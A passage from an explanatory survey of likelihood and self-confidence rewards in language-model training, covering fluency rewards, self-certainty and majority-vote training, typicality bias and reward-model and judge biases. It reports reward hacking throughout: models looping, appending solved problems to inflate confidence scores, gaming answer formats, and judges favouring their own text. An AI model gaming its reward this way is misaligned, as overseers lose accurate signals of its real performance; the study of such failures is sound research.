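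Lee and colleagues tried four scoring models, and grounding raised English BLEU by between 1.1 and 2.0 points with each. The differences were statistically significant, but the test compared sentences from one run of each type, and scores also varied between runs, in one case with a standard deviation of 1.9. The fact that scores rose with all four models is therefore better evidence than any single gain. During training, the translator without grounding reached a slightly higher likelihood than the one with grounding, even though its English was further from the human translations.

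### How much of this the reward explains

The experiments differed in ways that affect how hard the fluency reward could push and what it could do:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Hosking and Riedel | Xie and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, one layer | Fine-tuned BERT | Recurrent network, one layer |
| Fluency reward | Negative perplexity | Negative perplexity | Negative perplexity | Summed log-likelihood |
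| Outputs that training scored | Beam search | Beam search | Samples | Samples |
| Continued training on human text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for the first translator |

The weights on the fluency reward are hard to compare across papers. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 when fluency was the only reward, and 0.25 when they combined it with answerability, which they weighted at 0.5. They also rescaled rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so the weight of 0.1 does not mean that fluency had a tenth of the influence it would otherwise have had. Xie and colleagues used 0.2 for fluency and 1 for each of the other rewards. In later work on style transfer, Upadhyay and colleagues used 0.5 for fluency, 1 for content and 2 for style, and chose these values by rule of thumb.

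Continued training on human questions pulled the three question generators back towards ordinary text, much as a KL penalty would. Their results therefore probably understate what the fluency reward would do without it. Even with this restraint, Hosking and Riedel's generator still looped on the passage about Methodism after training with fluency as the only reward, although it predicted human questions slightly better than before.

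Beam search may also have caused that loop, since it often produces loops in models that have had no reinforcement learning. But Hosking and Riedel used beam search for every version of their generator, and the version without a reward wrote a clumsy but complete question about the same passage, so the reward made a difference there. The reward may have strengthened a tendency to loop under beam search, because training reinforced only outputs that beam search had already found. Yuan and colleagues report that they could not improve rewards at all when they used random samples.

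The discriminator reward serves as a rough control for the effects of reinforcement learning itself. Hosking and Riedel concluded that the discriminator never learned a useful difference between human and generated questions. Yet training on its score lowered perplexity by 9.4 and BLEU by 1.8, compared with 13.4 and 1.9 for the fluency reward. Much of the change may therefore come from repeatedly reinforcing beam-search outputs, whatever the reward. The control is imperfect because the discriminator may have picked up some signs of fluency.

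Other rewards can also produce repetition. In the translation game, training with only the German reward produced a message that ended "table table table", and messages grew so long that Lee and colleagues capped their length. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a model to describe a picture so that a second model could pick it out from a pair. When the model was rewarded only for success at this task, one of its descriptions was "it is camping" followed by more repeats of "camping".

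A fluency reward would have discouraged those descriptions. Their average log-likelihood was −442 under a language model that Lazaridou and colleagues used to measure drift, compared with about −9 for ordinary captions. Not every language model gives loops a high likelihood, especially from the first repeat of an odd word. Hosking and Riedel infer that their scoring model assigned a high probability to the loop about the church's founders, but they do not report the loop's perplexity. Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a KL penalty towards the original captioning model. The penalty raised the log-likelihood to −12 and the success rate of human listeners from 62% to 69%, still below the 78% for captions from the original model.

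Current systems still become repetitive when trained on other rewards. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a repetition score for stories by the open model Qwen3-4B rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after training on a rubric-based reward. A method that compared stories in pairs and made the criteria harder over time lowered it to 7.5. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, models fine-tuned directly to write about a given topic ended up repeating a few tokens, and their perplexity fell as a result, even though the training did not reward low perplexity.

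The narrower vocabulary in the translation game is the effect most clearly attributable to a fluency reward, because Lee and colleagues compared runs with and without it, and the German reward alone widened the vocabulary. The scores themselves show the penalty for rare names. The only evidence that the reward causes loops is a single printed example, and these studies contain no clear case of a template that the fluency reward alone produced.

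### Larger scoring models

These results might be due to weak scoring models. A recurrent network trained on 80,000 questions learns little about the world, and a large pretrained model should assign a higher probability to the name Kenji Mizoguchi. The closest modern counterpart to the early experiments is probably *Align-SLM* (2024), in which Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model that continues recorded speech without using text. For each prompt, they sampled several continuations, transcribed them, and used Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model, to compute the perplexity of each transcript given a transcript of the prompt.

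Lin and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better of two outputs more probable and the worse one less probable, relative to the original model. They used the continuation with the lowest perplexity as the better output and the one with the highest as the worse. Because simple repetition gives very low perplexity, they first excluded continuations with too many repeated word pairs from the candidates for the better output.

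| Training | Perplexity | GPT-4o rating (1–5) | Grammar test | Story-ending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 114.9 | 1.82 | 56.8% | 69.7% |
| Preference for low perplexity | 52.1 | 1.85 | 58.9% | 67.7% |
| Preference for a high rating from Mistral-7B | 100.5 | 2.06 | 58.1% | 74.2% |

When the reward was based on Mistral-7B's perplexity, perplexity fell by more than half, but OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the text's coherence, meaning and grammar about the same as before. The trained model became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and worse at telling a story's real ending from a random one. Using Mistral-7B's own ratings of each continuation as the reward worked better, although perplexity barely improved. Mistral-7B could evidently recognise better continuations, but its likelihoods reflected that judgement poorly.

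This is only a partial replication, because the generator was a speech model, the training did not use REINFORCE, and the scoring model took the prompt into account. The filter also removed the outputs most likely to turn into loops, so the experiment cannot show whether a large scoring model would have rewarded them.

In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) compared two trained models, DiDi-Instruct and MDLM, that fill in many tokens of a text at once. They scored the models' output with GPT-2 Large and with Qwen3-8B, a much newer and larger model. Both scoring models assigned higher likelihood to DiDi-Instruct's texts in all eight comparisons, with perplexities 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than for MDLM's. A language model acting as judge rated MDLM's texts higher in seven comparisons and equal in the other, and rated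 them more varied in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences.

Neither model had been trained on a fluency reward, so these results describe the score, not the effects of training on it. Amin and colleagues also prove that a better scoring model cannot solve the problem of texts being too alike. For any two scores computed on one text at a time, such as likelihood and variety of vocabulary, a generator that only ever writes two texts can achieve any optimal trade-off between the average scores.

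Current generators also differ in their starting perplexity. In 2017, Yuan and colleagues' generator wrote questions with twice the perplexity of human ones, so lowering perplexity at least moved it towards human writing. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) had Mistral-7B rewrite machine-generated text in a more human style. The rewrites had a perplexity of 9.0 under GPT-2, compared with 23.7 for human-written reference texts. Rewarding such a generator for lower perplexity would move it away from human writing from the first update.

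## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

The likelihood used as a reward can also come from the model being trained. Since 2025, researchers have trained reasoning models on problems without answer keys by rewarding the answers the model is most confident about. Researchers usually reward correct answers instead, which requires expert solutions in mathematics and test suites in programming. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid the need for these solutions and tests, and to prepare for models whose work people cannot easily check. They started from the observation that language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar or difficult problems.

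These rewards differ from most fluency rewards in two ways. They score an answer y given the problem x, so at the start of training an answer has to fit its problem to score well. The generator is also the scoring model, so every update to it changes the reward.

### Five rewards without an answer key

In the table, πₜ(v) is the probability the model assigns to token v at step t, yₜ is the token it generated, n is the length of the answer, and V is the vocabulary size.

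| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | (1/n) Σₜ log πₜ(yₜ) |
| Raw probability | π₁(y₁) × π₂(y₂) × … × πₙ(yₙ) |
| Negative token entropy | (1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ πₜ(v) log πₜ(v) |
| Self-certainty | −(1/nV) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V πₜ(v)) |
| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among several samples, otherwise 0 |

The first two depend on the tokens the model wrote, while negative token entropy and self-certainty depend on all the tokens it could have written. Self-certainty is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's predictions. It gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it can rise a lot when the model merely rules out unlikely tokens.

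A model can score well on self-certainty even when it splits most of the probability evenly between two tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, for example, if the model gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If it instead gives two tokens 49.99% each and the other two 0.01% each, the entropy rises to 0.70, so the entropy reward falls, but the self-certainty rises to 3.57.

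### The optimum when a model scores itself

With a frozen scoring model p, the best generator writes the mode of p. When the generator scores itself, the expected log-probability of its answers to a problem is

Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x) = −H(π)

When a generator is rewarded with the log-probability it assigns to its own answer, its expected reward is minus its entropy. This reaches its maximum of zero when the generator always writes the same answer to a given problem, so a model that always writes "7" gets the same reward as one that always writes a correct proof. Rewarding raw probability has the same optima, because its expected value is Σ π(y|x)², the chance that two independent samples are identical, which is 1 for every deterministic model.

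The starting distribution therefore determines where training ends. In the simple model of early stopping used earlier, rewarding a generator with its own log-probability makes the log-odds between two texts grow at a rate equal to their current value. After training time s, the distribution is proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power e^s. If a frozen copy of the starting model supplies the reward instead, the power is 1 + s. In the example with one template and 990 specific texts, the template makes up 35% of the output at s = 1 and more than 99.99% at s = 2, compared with 9% and 50% under the frozen scorer.

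A KL penalty towards the starting model π₀ also does less here. Adding one with weight β gives

J(π) = −(1 − β) H(π) + β Σ π(y|x) log π₀(y|x)

For any β up to 1, the optimum is the mode of the starting model, with no variety left. Above 1, the optimum is a distribution proportional to π₀ raised to the power β/(β − 1). With a frozen scorer, some variety remains at every positive β. Zhao and colleagues give a default β of 0.005, but they also rescale the reward, so their value is not directly comparable with the threshold of 1.

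The rescaling comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the variant of REINFORCE that most of these experiments use. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Small differences in confidence can therefore affect training as much as large ones, and the effect doesn't necessarily shrink as the answers converge.

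*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that maximising negative token entropy amounts to minimising the model's entropy. It gives similar results for mean log-probability and self-certainty under simplifying assumptions. However, its proof for self-certainty uses the gradient of the score itself, whereas GRPO treats the score as a fixed number for each answer.

Entropy and self-certainty at a given step are the same whichever token the model picks, so GRPO cannot use them to reward a token for being likely. It can only reward tokens that lead to text where the following tokens are easy to predict, such as a loop or a very easy calculation. When Zhao and colleagues optimised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose and then collapsed. Training stayed stable over the same period when they used self-certainty as the reward in GRPO.

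### Early results with self-certainty

Zhao and colleagues call their method Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty as the only reward. They compared this with the same training using rewards based on correct answers or on majority votes.

| Reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
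|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority voting | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Self-certainty achieved most of the gain in mathematics without an answer key, and it was the only reward that improved programming. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, also improved. But the main runs lasted only 58 updates, about one pass through the problems, so they were too short to show whether the gains last.

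### Gains followed by collapse

He and colleagues published longer comparisons in March 2026. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with each of the five rewards in turn. They tuned the settings for each reward and tested the models on three sets of competition problems, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem.

At first, training on majority votes matched or exceeded training on correct answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The other rewards also produced early gains, but they failed in different ways:

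| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Raw probability | Answers became too short |
| Mean log-probability | Repetitive text |
| Negative token entropy | Repetitive text |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Majority voting | Slow decline |

The first three failures match two biases: summed scores favour short text, and averaged scores favour loops. Majority voting avoids both because it uses only the final answer.

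He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of sampled answers per problem. Nearly all settings eventually failed. When they combined the most stable ones in a longer run, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. Majority voting failed sooner with more samples per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass.

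They conclude that collapse is inevitable for rewards of this kind. In their own runs, however, self-certainty stayed stable regardless of the number of samples, though accuracy barely improved. Those runs covered only a single pass, so they do not rule out a later collapse.

The time to collapse also depends on the model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. propose using the collapse step as a low-compute test of which models are worth training. The correlation suggests that a model lasts longer when its confident answers are more often right.

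### Loops, short answers and extra problems

Zhao and colleagues saw more extreme versions of these failures. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already produced a fair amount of repetitive text, with negative token entropy as the reward. After a few updates, it wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-3B did not collapse as quickly. Over two passes through the data, its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with self-certainty, then declined steadily as its answers grew longer.

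They also tested log-probability as the reward. Using the sum over tokens quickly shortened the 3B model's answers and lowered its accuracy. With the average per token, the 1.5B model wrote increasingly long answers until training became unstable. So the choice between a sum and a mean determined whether answers got shorter or longer, as it does with a frozen scorer.

When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the generator learned after about 100 updates to answer the question and then append another problem that was already solved. The extra text raised the response's average self-certainty, and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model was the scorer, possibly because its confidence in its ordinary answers also rises during training, so an easy extra problem adds less to the average.

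Updating the scorer during training does not always prevent this kind of exploitation, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that it does. The entropy and log-probability rewards also came from the current model, which quickly learned to exploit them. Even with self-certainty from the current model, Qwen2.5-7B increasingly answered the question and then started on an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers per problem before training worked.

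### What the early gains consist of

Zhang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on mathematics, using self-certainty, negative token entropy and mean log-probability as rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, sometimes below its starting level. To find out what had improved, they sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the MATH500 problems by correctness and format. A correct answer in the wrong format received no credit.

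| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 235 |

In the first 20 updates, the model's score rose by 28 problems even though it gave two fewer right answers. It had learned to put its answers where the grading program looked for them. By update 40, it was giving 30 fewer right answers than at the start.

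Formatting may also explain a result from He and colleagues. They trained a model on its majority votes for 32 problems where its most common answer was nearly always wrong. This reinforced the wrong answers, but accuracy on other problems still rose. The votes contained almost no information about correct answers, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as format or a more consistent way of working.

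Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to the model having fewer opportunities to change course. Words such as "but" and "wait" often come at points where many continuations are possible, so a reward for certainty discourages them. During 80 updates with self-certainty as the reward, these words became 37% less frequent in Qwen3-1.7B and more than 50% less frequent in Qwen2.5-3B. This is a correlation, and the words were already becoming rarer while scores were rising. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can use too many of these words at first and too few later.

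Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these models' lower entropy was the reason by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with up to 15% of the tuned model improved substantially, while one with 20% improved little or not at all. The results fit this explanation, but mixtures with more of the tuned model probably also had fewer formatting errors to correct.

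He et al. add that base models with higher entropy tend to collapse sooner. Both findings can be true, because a higher-entropy model can improve more by settling on a format and is also easier to push towards a wrong answer.

### The case for sharpening

Confidence rewards can still help if a model's most probable answers are better than its typical ones. Audrey Huang and colleagues made this idea precise in 2024. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026), they described self-improvement as sharpening, which moves probability towards responses to which the model already gives high probability. A model may give a correct solution a higher probability than any other single response, yet rarely produce it because there are so many alternatives. Sharpening would make that solution common without adding any new knowledge to the model.

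In 2025, Karan and Du showed that sharpening can work without any training. Their method, power sampling, draws answers from a distribution proportional to p(y|x)^α, where p is the original model and α is at least 1. The same distribution is optimal for a log-likelihood reward from a frozen scorer with a KL penalty of weight β, where α = 1 + 1/β. They used α = 4, which corresponds to β = 1/3. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, report that the method can match reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks while keeping more variety. If so, some of what training appears to add must already be present in the original model's probabilities.

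Xiao and colleagues also derive when sharpening helps. Let P be the probability that a sampled answer is right. As α increases,

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × δ

Here δ is the average log-likelihood of right answers minus that of wrong ones, under the current distribution. If half the answers are right and δ is 2, raising α by 0.1 raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points. If δ is negative, raising α lowers accuracy. When α is very large, accuracy depends only on the most probable right answer and the most probable wrong answer.

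The sign of δ can change along the way. Suppose a problem has ten right solutions with a probability of 0.05 each, one wrong solution with 0.1, and 400 other wrong solutions with 0.001 each:

| Power α | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 71% | 56% | 38% | 4% |

Sharpening first removes the many improbable mistakes, which raises accuracy. It then concentrates on the one probable mistake, which lowers it. This can produce a rise and fall like the one He and colleagues observed, even without loops or formatting.

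Majority voting would do better on this problem. If all ten right solutions reach the same final answer and the wrong ones disagree, the right answer gets half the votes and the next most common answer gets a tenth. Likelihood scores each written solution separately, so reaching the same answer doesn't raise the scores of the ten right ones.

Xiao and colleagues tested different powers on 20 problems from MATH500, using a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Accuracy was highest at a power of 16 on one problem, had already reached 100% at a power of 2 on another, and peaked at intermediate powers on others. The best single power was 2, but its accuracy was on average 13 percentage points lower than that obtained by choosing the best power for each problem. Their method adjusts the power during sampling, using agreement among the answers as a substitute for knowing which are right.

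He et al. studied the same question by training a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems from MATH500, with mean log-probability as the reward. Training changed whether the greedy-decoded answer was correct on only three problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model assigned a higher probability to the answer it already favoured.

Sharpening each problem separately does not explain all of the improvement. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition and tested it on the same problems. Its average accuracy reached 68.1%, about 17 points above the 50.8% that the original model scored by majority vote over 1,024 answers. If training had only made the model settle on its original majority answers, its accuracy could not have exceeded 50.8%, so training on some problems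 must have changed the answers to others.

### The same answer to every problem

That influence between problems can also be harmful. Ding notes that in extreme cases, training on majority votes ends with the model giving the same answer to every problem. He and colleagues found that over 600 steps, training on 128 or fewer problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse.

Ding explains this with a model in which every problem has two possible answers. The preference for one over the other in problem i is

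zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is a bias that all the problems share and λ is the strength of its influence. The bias could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v collects the signal from all of them. The fixed words of a summary template have the same advantage, since they earn reward on every article.

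A small shared bias keeps growing while the problems are undecided. With three sampled answers per problem, that means until the preferred answer to a typical problem has a probability of about 79%. More problems slow down the individual preferences, so the bias has longer to grow. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems, where δ is now the initial size of the shared bias and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. In Ding's simulations, the threshold came when λ²NG reached about 2.6. If each preferred answer starts at 62% and λ is 0.1, that works out at about 500 problems. Doubling λ cuts it to about 130.

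Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that setting. Predictions for individual training runs were less accurate and underestimated how often the network would collapse. The theory covers majority voting rather than likelihood rewards, but the same arithmetic should favour a shared habit that raises confidence on every problem.

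Other work from late 2026 uses confidence selectively. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) notes that even self-certainty can make entropy collapse, and replaces the raw score with comparisons between answers. *DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework, still offers self-certainty, entropy and probability as rewards, but warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors.

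### Mathematics and open-ended writing

Sharpening suits mathematics because different correct derivations lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to many different ones. If a model usually reasons correctly, the probabilities of the correct derivations add up to make the right answer likely. Sharpening may leave only one of these derivations, but the user loses little as long as that one is correct.

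Good stories about the same subject share no final answer, so a majority vote can't identify them. He and colleagues acknowledge that many general tasks lack a suitable voting rule. The probability is also divided among the good stories, as it was among the 990 specific texts, so the most probable single story is likely to have common words and few details. Even if that story were excellent, a model that gave it to everyone who made the same request would lose variety, which isn't a loss when everyone needs the same correct proof.

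The sharpening formula also applies to writing. The average of any fixed quality measure rises with α when quality and log-likelihood are positively correlated under the current distribution, and falls when they are negatively correlated. Human ratings of GPT-2's text rose with likelihood until perplexity fell to about 7, then declined. Some sharpening should therefore improve the prose of a model that makes many mistakes, but further sharpening should make it worse. If a model already writes fluently, the decline may start almost at once.

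One result seems to point the other way. After Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with self-certainty, its score rose from 29.2 to 40.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions that uses another language model as the judge. But the training problems were mathematical, and training began from a base model that had not yet learned to respond in a chat. Training Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty raised its score from 3.7 to 7.1, but training it on correct answers raised the score almost as much, to 6.9. AlpacaEval judges each response separately, so it would not detect a model that had begun to answer many requests in the same way.

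Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing can have several valid outcomes, and that a reward is easier to exploit when it depends less on independent evidence. In mathematics, a developer can hold back some problems with known answers and stop training when accuracy on them starts to fall. For a story, the comparable check is a human reader or a model trained to imitate one.

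## Likelihood bias in human preferences, reward models and judges

Developers of chat assistants ask people to compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write high-scoring answers, usually with a KL penalty.

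Nobody adds a fluency reward here. But if people tend to choose the more familiar wording when two answers are equally good, the reward model learns that habit too, and the assistant gets a hidden reward for likelihood. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the habit typicality bias and argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse in assistants. They write the reward as

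r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log p(y|x) + ε(x)

Here u is the true usefulness of answer y to request x, α is the weight of the bias and ε is noise. The probability p comes from a base model, which is a language model before training as an assistant. They expect α to be positive because, according to psychology, people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

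### Estimating the weight of the bias

In the HelpSteer dataset, annotators rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings to test whether the difference in mean log-likelihood predicts which answer is rated more helpful. The estimated coefficient on that difference, α, is 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 (standard error 0.07 for both). At α = 0.57, halving an answer's perplexity multiplies its odds of being rated more helpful by about 1.5. A second calculation with all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for differences in correctness, gave 0.46 and 0.49.

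These figures probably overstate the bias, because the calculation on the matched pairs used likelihood as its only predictor. Two equally correct answers can still differ in relevance, completeness and clarity. Since p(y|x) is conditioned on the request, an answer that addresses the request should be more probable than one that strays from it, so part of α may reflect real quality. Length could also contribute, since long answers tend to have better mean scores and annotators may find them more helpful.

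In a broader check, five base models scored 2,500 pairs from each of four preference collections and gave the preferred answer the higher probability between 52% and 62% of the time. This check has the same weakness, since its result could come from typicality bias or simply from better answers tending to be more probable. GPT-4 made the choices in one of the collections, so those choices aren't evidence of what people prefer.

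### How much sharpening the bias could cause

With a KL penalty of weight β towards the base model, the optimal policy for this reward is proportional to p(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(x, y)/β), the same result as for a task reward plus a weighted fluency reward. Among equally useful answers, the relative probabilities depend only on the power of p. Zhang and colleagues argue that such ties are common in creative writing, where typicality bias would then break them.

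However, their derivation applies α to an answer's total log-likelihood, while their estimate comes from the mean per token. Applying the estimate consistently means dividing it by the number of tokens. For α = 0.57, the powers are:

| Answer length in tokens | α applied to the total, β = 0.1 | α applied to the mean, β = 0.1 | α applied to the mean, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.57 | 58 |
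| 50 | 6.7 | 1.11 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1.03 | 3.9 |

In the earlier example with one template and 990 specific texts, a power of 1.03 leaves the template with about 1% of the output, while a power of 6.7 gives it more than 99.9%. So the measured bias is too small to make long answers collapse under a fairly strong penalty. It could do so at β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, although training usually stops well before the optimum. Short outputs such as jokes and names are most at risk of collapse at either setting.

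In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), responses that passed a program's checks earned a bonus that rose with their mean log-likelihood given the request. With this bonus, the responses' perplexity under the original model fell from 4.5 to 2.0, and their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.71 to 0.18, and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

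Chat assistants seldom write long loops like these, so any hidden likelihood reward must be weaker than this one, or something must counteract it. Human raters are the obvious candidate, since they would give a looping answer a much lower score however probable its wording. They are less able to notice a joke that recurs across answers, because each rater sees only a few.

### Asking for several answers at once

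To illustrate the problem, Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee. Each time, it told one in which the coffee filed a police report because it "got mugged". Their remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, and the program picks from the list.

They reason that a collapsed model gives the most probable reply to any prompt. When asked for one joke, it gives the stock joke, but when asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it gives a varied set, which may roughly follow the distribution the base model learned.

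They tested the prompt on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, collecting 30 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task. The automatic score in the table is 100 minus the average similarity in meaning between outputs. The human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Measure | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
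|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | Automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | Automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems | Human | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Human | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Human | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The full prompt raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 on automatic measures. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced most of that gain: 59% for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. In human ratings the probabilities mattered more, at least for stories, where the plain list made almost no difference. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, but larger models avoided the drop when the prompt first asked them to think step by step.

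*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. It used questions with many valid answers and measured how many of them a model covered. With up to 50 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 89.8% after a plain request for all the answers, 68.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt, and 84.3% when the plain request also asked for probabilities. The corresponding figures for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters were 88.6%, 79.2% and 89.8%. These results do not contradict the human ratings, because listing known answers is a different task from writing stories. But they suggest that much of the effect comes from putting several answers in one reply, where the model can take account of what it has already written.

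The prompt's success is also weak evidence about the cause of collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the prompt raised diversity at every stage of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers before it learns from any preferences. The result shows that the model can still produce varied answers, whatever made its single answers so uniform.

### Biases that reward models add

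A reward model is usually trained from a language model, and could inherit a bias towards likely text from it even if the raters had no such bias. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a small effect of this kind. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu scored eight models' answers to 977 prompts, and each group ranked answers from its own base model or model family higher than the other groups did. The effect held regardless of the data used to train the reward models.

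Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured sensitivity to style more directly. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more predictable an answer was to that model than to the others, and compared these figures with the scores that five reward models gave to 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. A reward model may therefore penalise a particular model's style as well as reward it. To isolate style, they subtracted the typical predictability across models, so their test cannot show whether reward models favour text that is predictable to every language model, the preference that typicality bias refers to.

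In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models overvalued frequent words. Frequent words also tend to be more positive, which may explain part of the effect for this question. The scores still differed greatly from likelihood. One small reward model gave some of its highest scores to "felicity" and "sonder", while the chat models they tested gave high probability to words such as "The" and "A".

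In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. On these pairs, the features correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

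A likelihood bonus would probably affect two of the features, vagueness and jargon, in opposite ways. The vague version of an answer about exercise says that it "supports health, and enhances well-being", while the specific version mentions visceral fat, inflammation and diabetes. The vague wording is probably easier to predict. The version with jargon replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis", which is almost certainly harder to predict. Yet reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on both features, generally because the models favoured the vaguer version or the one with more jargon.

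The likely explanation for both results is that reward models pick up whatever features distinguish the winning answers in their training data. A single preference for probable text cannot explain both. In a sample of that data, when only one answer had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models relied on such cues in cases where people did not.

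### Language-model judges and predictable text

Developers also use language models as judges in place of human raters. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight such judges with users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's.

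To find out why language-model judges favour their own answers, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity under the judge. Four of six open models favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. The researchers concluded that judges favour familiar text, and that a judge's own answers benefit because they are familiar. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference, but the researchers could not include it in this test because its perplexities were unavailable.

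Low perplexity can also mean that an answer agrees with what the judge model would have generated. If the model has learned the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will assign that answer a high probability and also grade it as correct. Part of the correlation between low perplexity and high scores could therefore come from agreement on content rather than a bias toward familiar wording.

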